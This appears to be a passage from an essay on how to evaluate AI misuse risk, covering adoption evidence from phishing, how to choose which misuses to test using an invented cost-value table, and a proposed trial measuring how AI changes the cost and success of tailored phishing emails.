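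*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* argues that a model's score on hacking tasks is a poor measure of risk without evidence of how often attackers would use the ability and how much harm they would do. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. The paper recommends including economic measures in evaluations and working more closely with companies that see real attacks.

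The paper supports this argument with figures on phishing. One industry group recorded a steady rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domains. If the loss of free domains reduced phishing that much, writing the emails was probably not what limited it. The paper also points to research on altered images that fool AI vision systems. Thousands of papers discuss these attacks, but according to the paper, there is no known documented case of a criminal using the mathematical methods they describe to cause harm.

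The argument relies on low adoption as a sign of low risk, but adoption can change quickly. According to the paper, few attackers seemed to be using AI to write phishing emails. By April 2025, according to Hao and colleagues, models were writing about half of spam. This doesn't refute the point about bottlenecks, since criminals can adopt a convenient tool without doing much more harm. But it does show that evaluators can't wait for adoption data before deciding what to test.

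### Soon or severe?

Evaluators could test the kinds of misuse that are likely to arrive next. They would soon learn whether their predictions were right. If a trial found that AI halves the cost of tailored extortion, for instance, researchers could check whether such cases increased over the following year. Banks and email providers would also have time to prepare. AISI calls the period between learning of a dangerous ability and criminals being able to use it an "adaptation buffer", and an evaluation could help defenders use that time.

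The opposing approach is to test for the gravest harms first. Banks, police and the public can learn from a new kind of fraud and limit the next one, but a pandemic could kill millions before anyone could apply its lessons, so a low probability is a poor reason to delay testing. But the low probability also makes these tests hard to validate. If no attack happens, the evaluators may have overestimated the danger, safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

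The disagreement depends partly on how much defenders learn from experience. Romance-baiting scams have caused huge losses for years, and everyone trying to stop them has had plenty of evidence. If more evidence doesn't lead to better defences, being able to check a forecast is less useful than it seems. On the other side, tests for grave harms are less useful if developers would apply the strictest safeguards whatever the result, but test results sometimes change what developers do. After its trial, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

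For misuse that is already routine, monitoring is often more useful than another uplift trial. We already know that spammers can benefit from AI, so it would be more informative to repeat Hao and colleagues' measurement every few months, or to track how many scam workers use AI and for what. Goldstein and Sastry note that observed use is direct evidence, so there is no need to guess what criminals would do.

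Trials are still useful after misuse becomes routine. Monitoring might show that AI writes most romance-scam messages without revealing whether victims lose more money to them than to messages written by people. A trial can measure that difference, and it can test a warning or filter before a bank adopts it.

### Three misuses in three orders

An invented example shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Suppose evaluators can test only one of three misuses. Each has some chance of arriving within a year and would do some amount of harm if it did. The test result also has some chance of changing a decision, such as whether to release a model or add a safeguard, and that change would prevent a tenth of the harm.

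The value of the test is then

chance of arrival × harm × chance of changing a decision × 0.1

| Misuse and stage of arrival | Chance within a year | Harm if it arrives | Expected harm | Chance the test changes a decision | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored invoice fraud against small firms, routine use | 90% | $1 billion | $900 million | 2% | $1.8 million |
| Tailored extortion with stolen files, routine use | 40% | $5 billion | $2 billion | 30% | $60 million |
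| Biological attack with AI's help, first documented case | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion | 5% | $25 million |

In this example, invoice fraud is expected to arrive first, the biological attack has the highest expected harm, and extortion is the most valuable to test. Testing for fraud has little value because everyone already expects it, so the result would seldom surprise them. Testing for the biological attack is unlikely to change a decision because the developer already applies strong safeguards.

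This ranking is sensitive to the estimates behind it. The biological test would be as valuable as the extortion test if the chance of a biological attack were 0.24% instead of 0.1%, and nobody can estimate such a small probability accurately enough to distinguish those two figures. The tests would also be equally valuable if the biological test had a 12% chance of changing a decision instead of 5%. Someone who thinks a pandemic would do much more than $5 trillion of damage would put the biological test first.

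The quality of the test also matters. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it 64% of the time. Decision-makers might then ignore the result or, worse, take it as proof of safety. Spending more on one good trial can be better than running three that are too small.

Cost could also change which tests evaluators choose. A test worth $1.8 million is still worth running if it costs $100,000, and a phishing trial is much easier to run than a laboratory trial. Evaluators should therefore compare each test's value with its cost before discarding the least valuable one.

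### A test of the shift claim

To test the shift claim, researchers would have to measure both the cost and the success of tailoring, with and without AI. The phishing trials are good models for measuring success, but they don't compare attackers of different skill using the same tools.

A suitable trial would recruit novices and people with professional experience of phishing tests, and randomly assign half of each group to use AI. Every participant would write an email to each person on the same list of targets. Other targets would receive either a good generic email or one written by an AI system working alone. The researchers would record the time and money spent per target, including time spent correcting the AI's mistakes.

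They could then calculate the break-even value for each kind of attacker. Here is what the results might look like, with invented figures:

| Attacker | Tools | Cost per target | Gain over a generic email | Break-even value of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Ordinary | $10 | 20 points | $50 |
| Experienced | AI | $1 | 20 points | $5 |
| Novice | Ordinary | $10 | 4 points | $250 |
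| Novice | AI | $1 | 10 points | $10 |
| AI alone | AI | $0.05 | 10 points | $0.50 |

A trial that measured only success would find no uplift for the experienced attackers in this table, because their emails work equally well with and without AI. But AI lowers their break-even value tenfold. It lowers the novices' value 25-fold, because it makes their emails cheaper and more effective. The novices would do even better by leaving the work to the AI, as the novices in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues often would have.

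The researchers should also vary what the attackers can find out about their targets. One group could receive only a name and job title, another could search the web, and a third could read the mailbox of an invented company with volunteers playing its staff. This would show which facts make an email more successful and which cost more to collect than they are worth. If private emails helped far more than public facts, cheaper web research would do little to shift attacks towards ordinary people.

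Such a trial would need only about 280 recipients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 4% to 10%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 in each group. The trial would also need many attackers, because one talented attacker could write all the best emails, and the analysis would have to treat emails by the same person as related.

Goldstein and Sastry suggest doing this ethically by adding the experiment to phishing training that a company has already planned. The recipients' employer would have agreed to the test, and nobody would lose money. The trial therefore could not measure how hard it is to collect the proceeds of a real fraud. Researchers would have to take that cost from investigations and court cases and add it to the break-even value.

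Repeating the trial every year with the latest models would show whether the break-even value keeps falling. Researchers could compare the trend with the share of real attacks that are tailored, which email providers can best measure.
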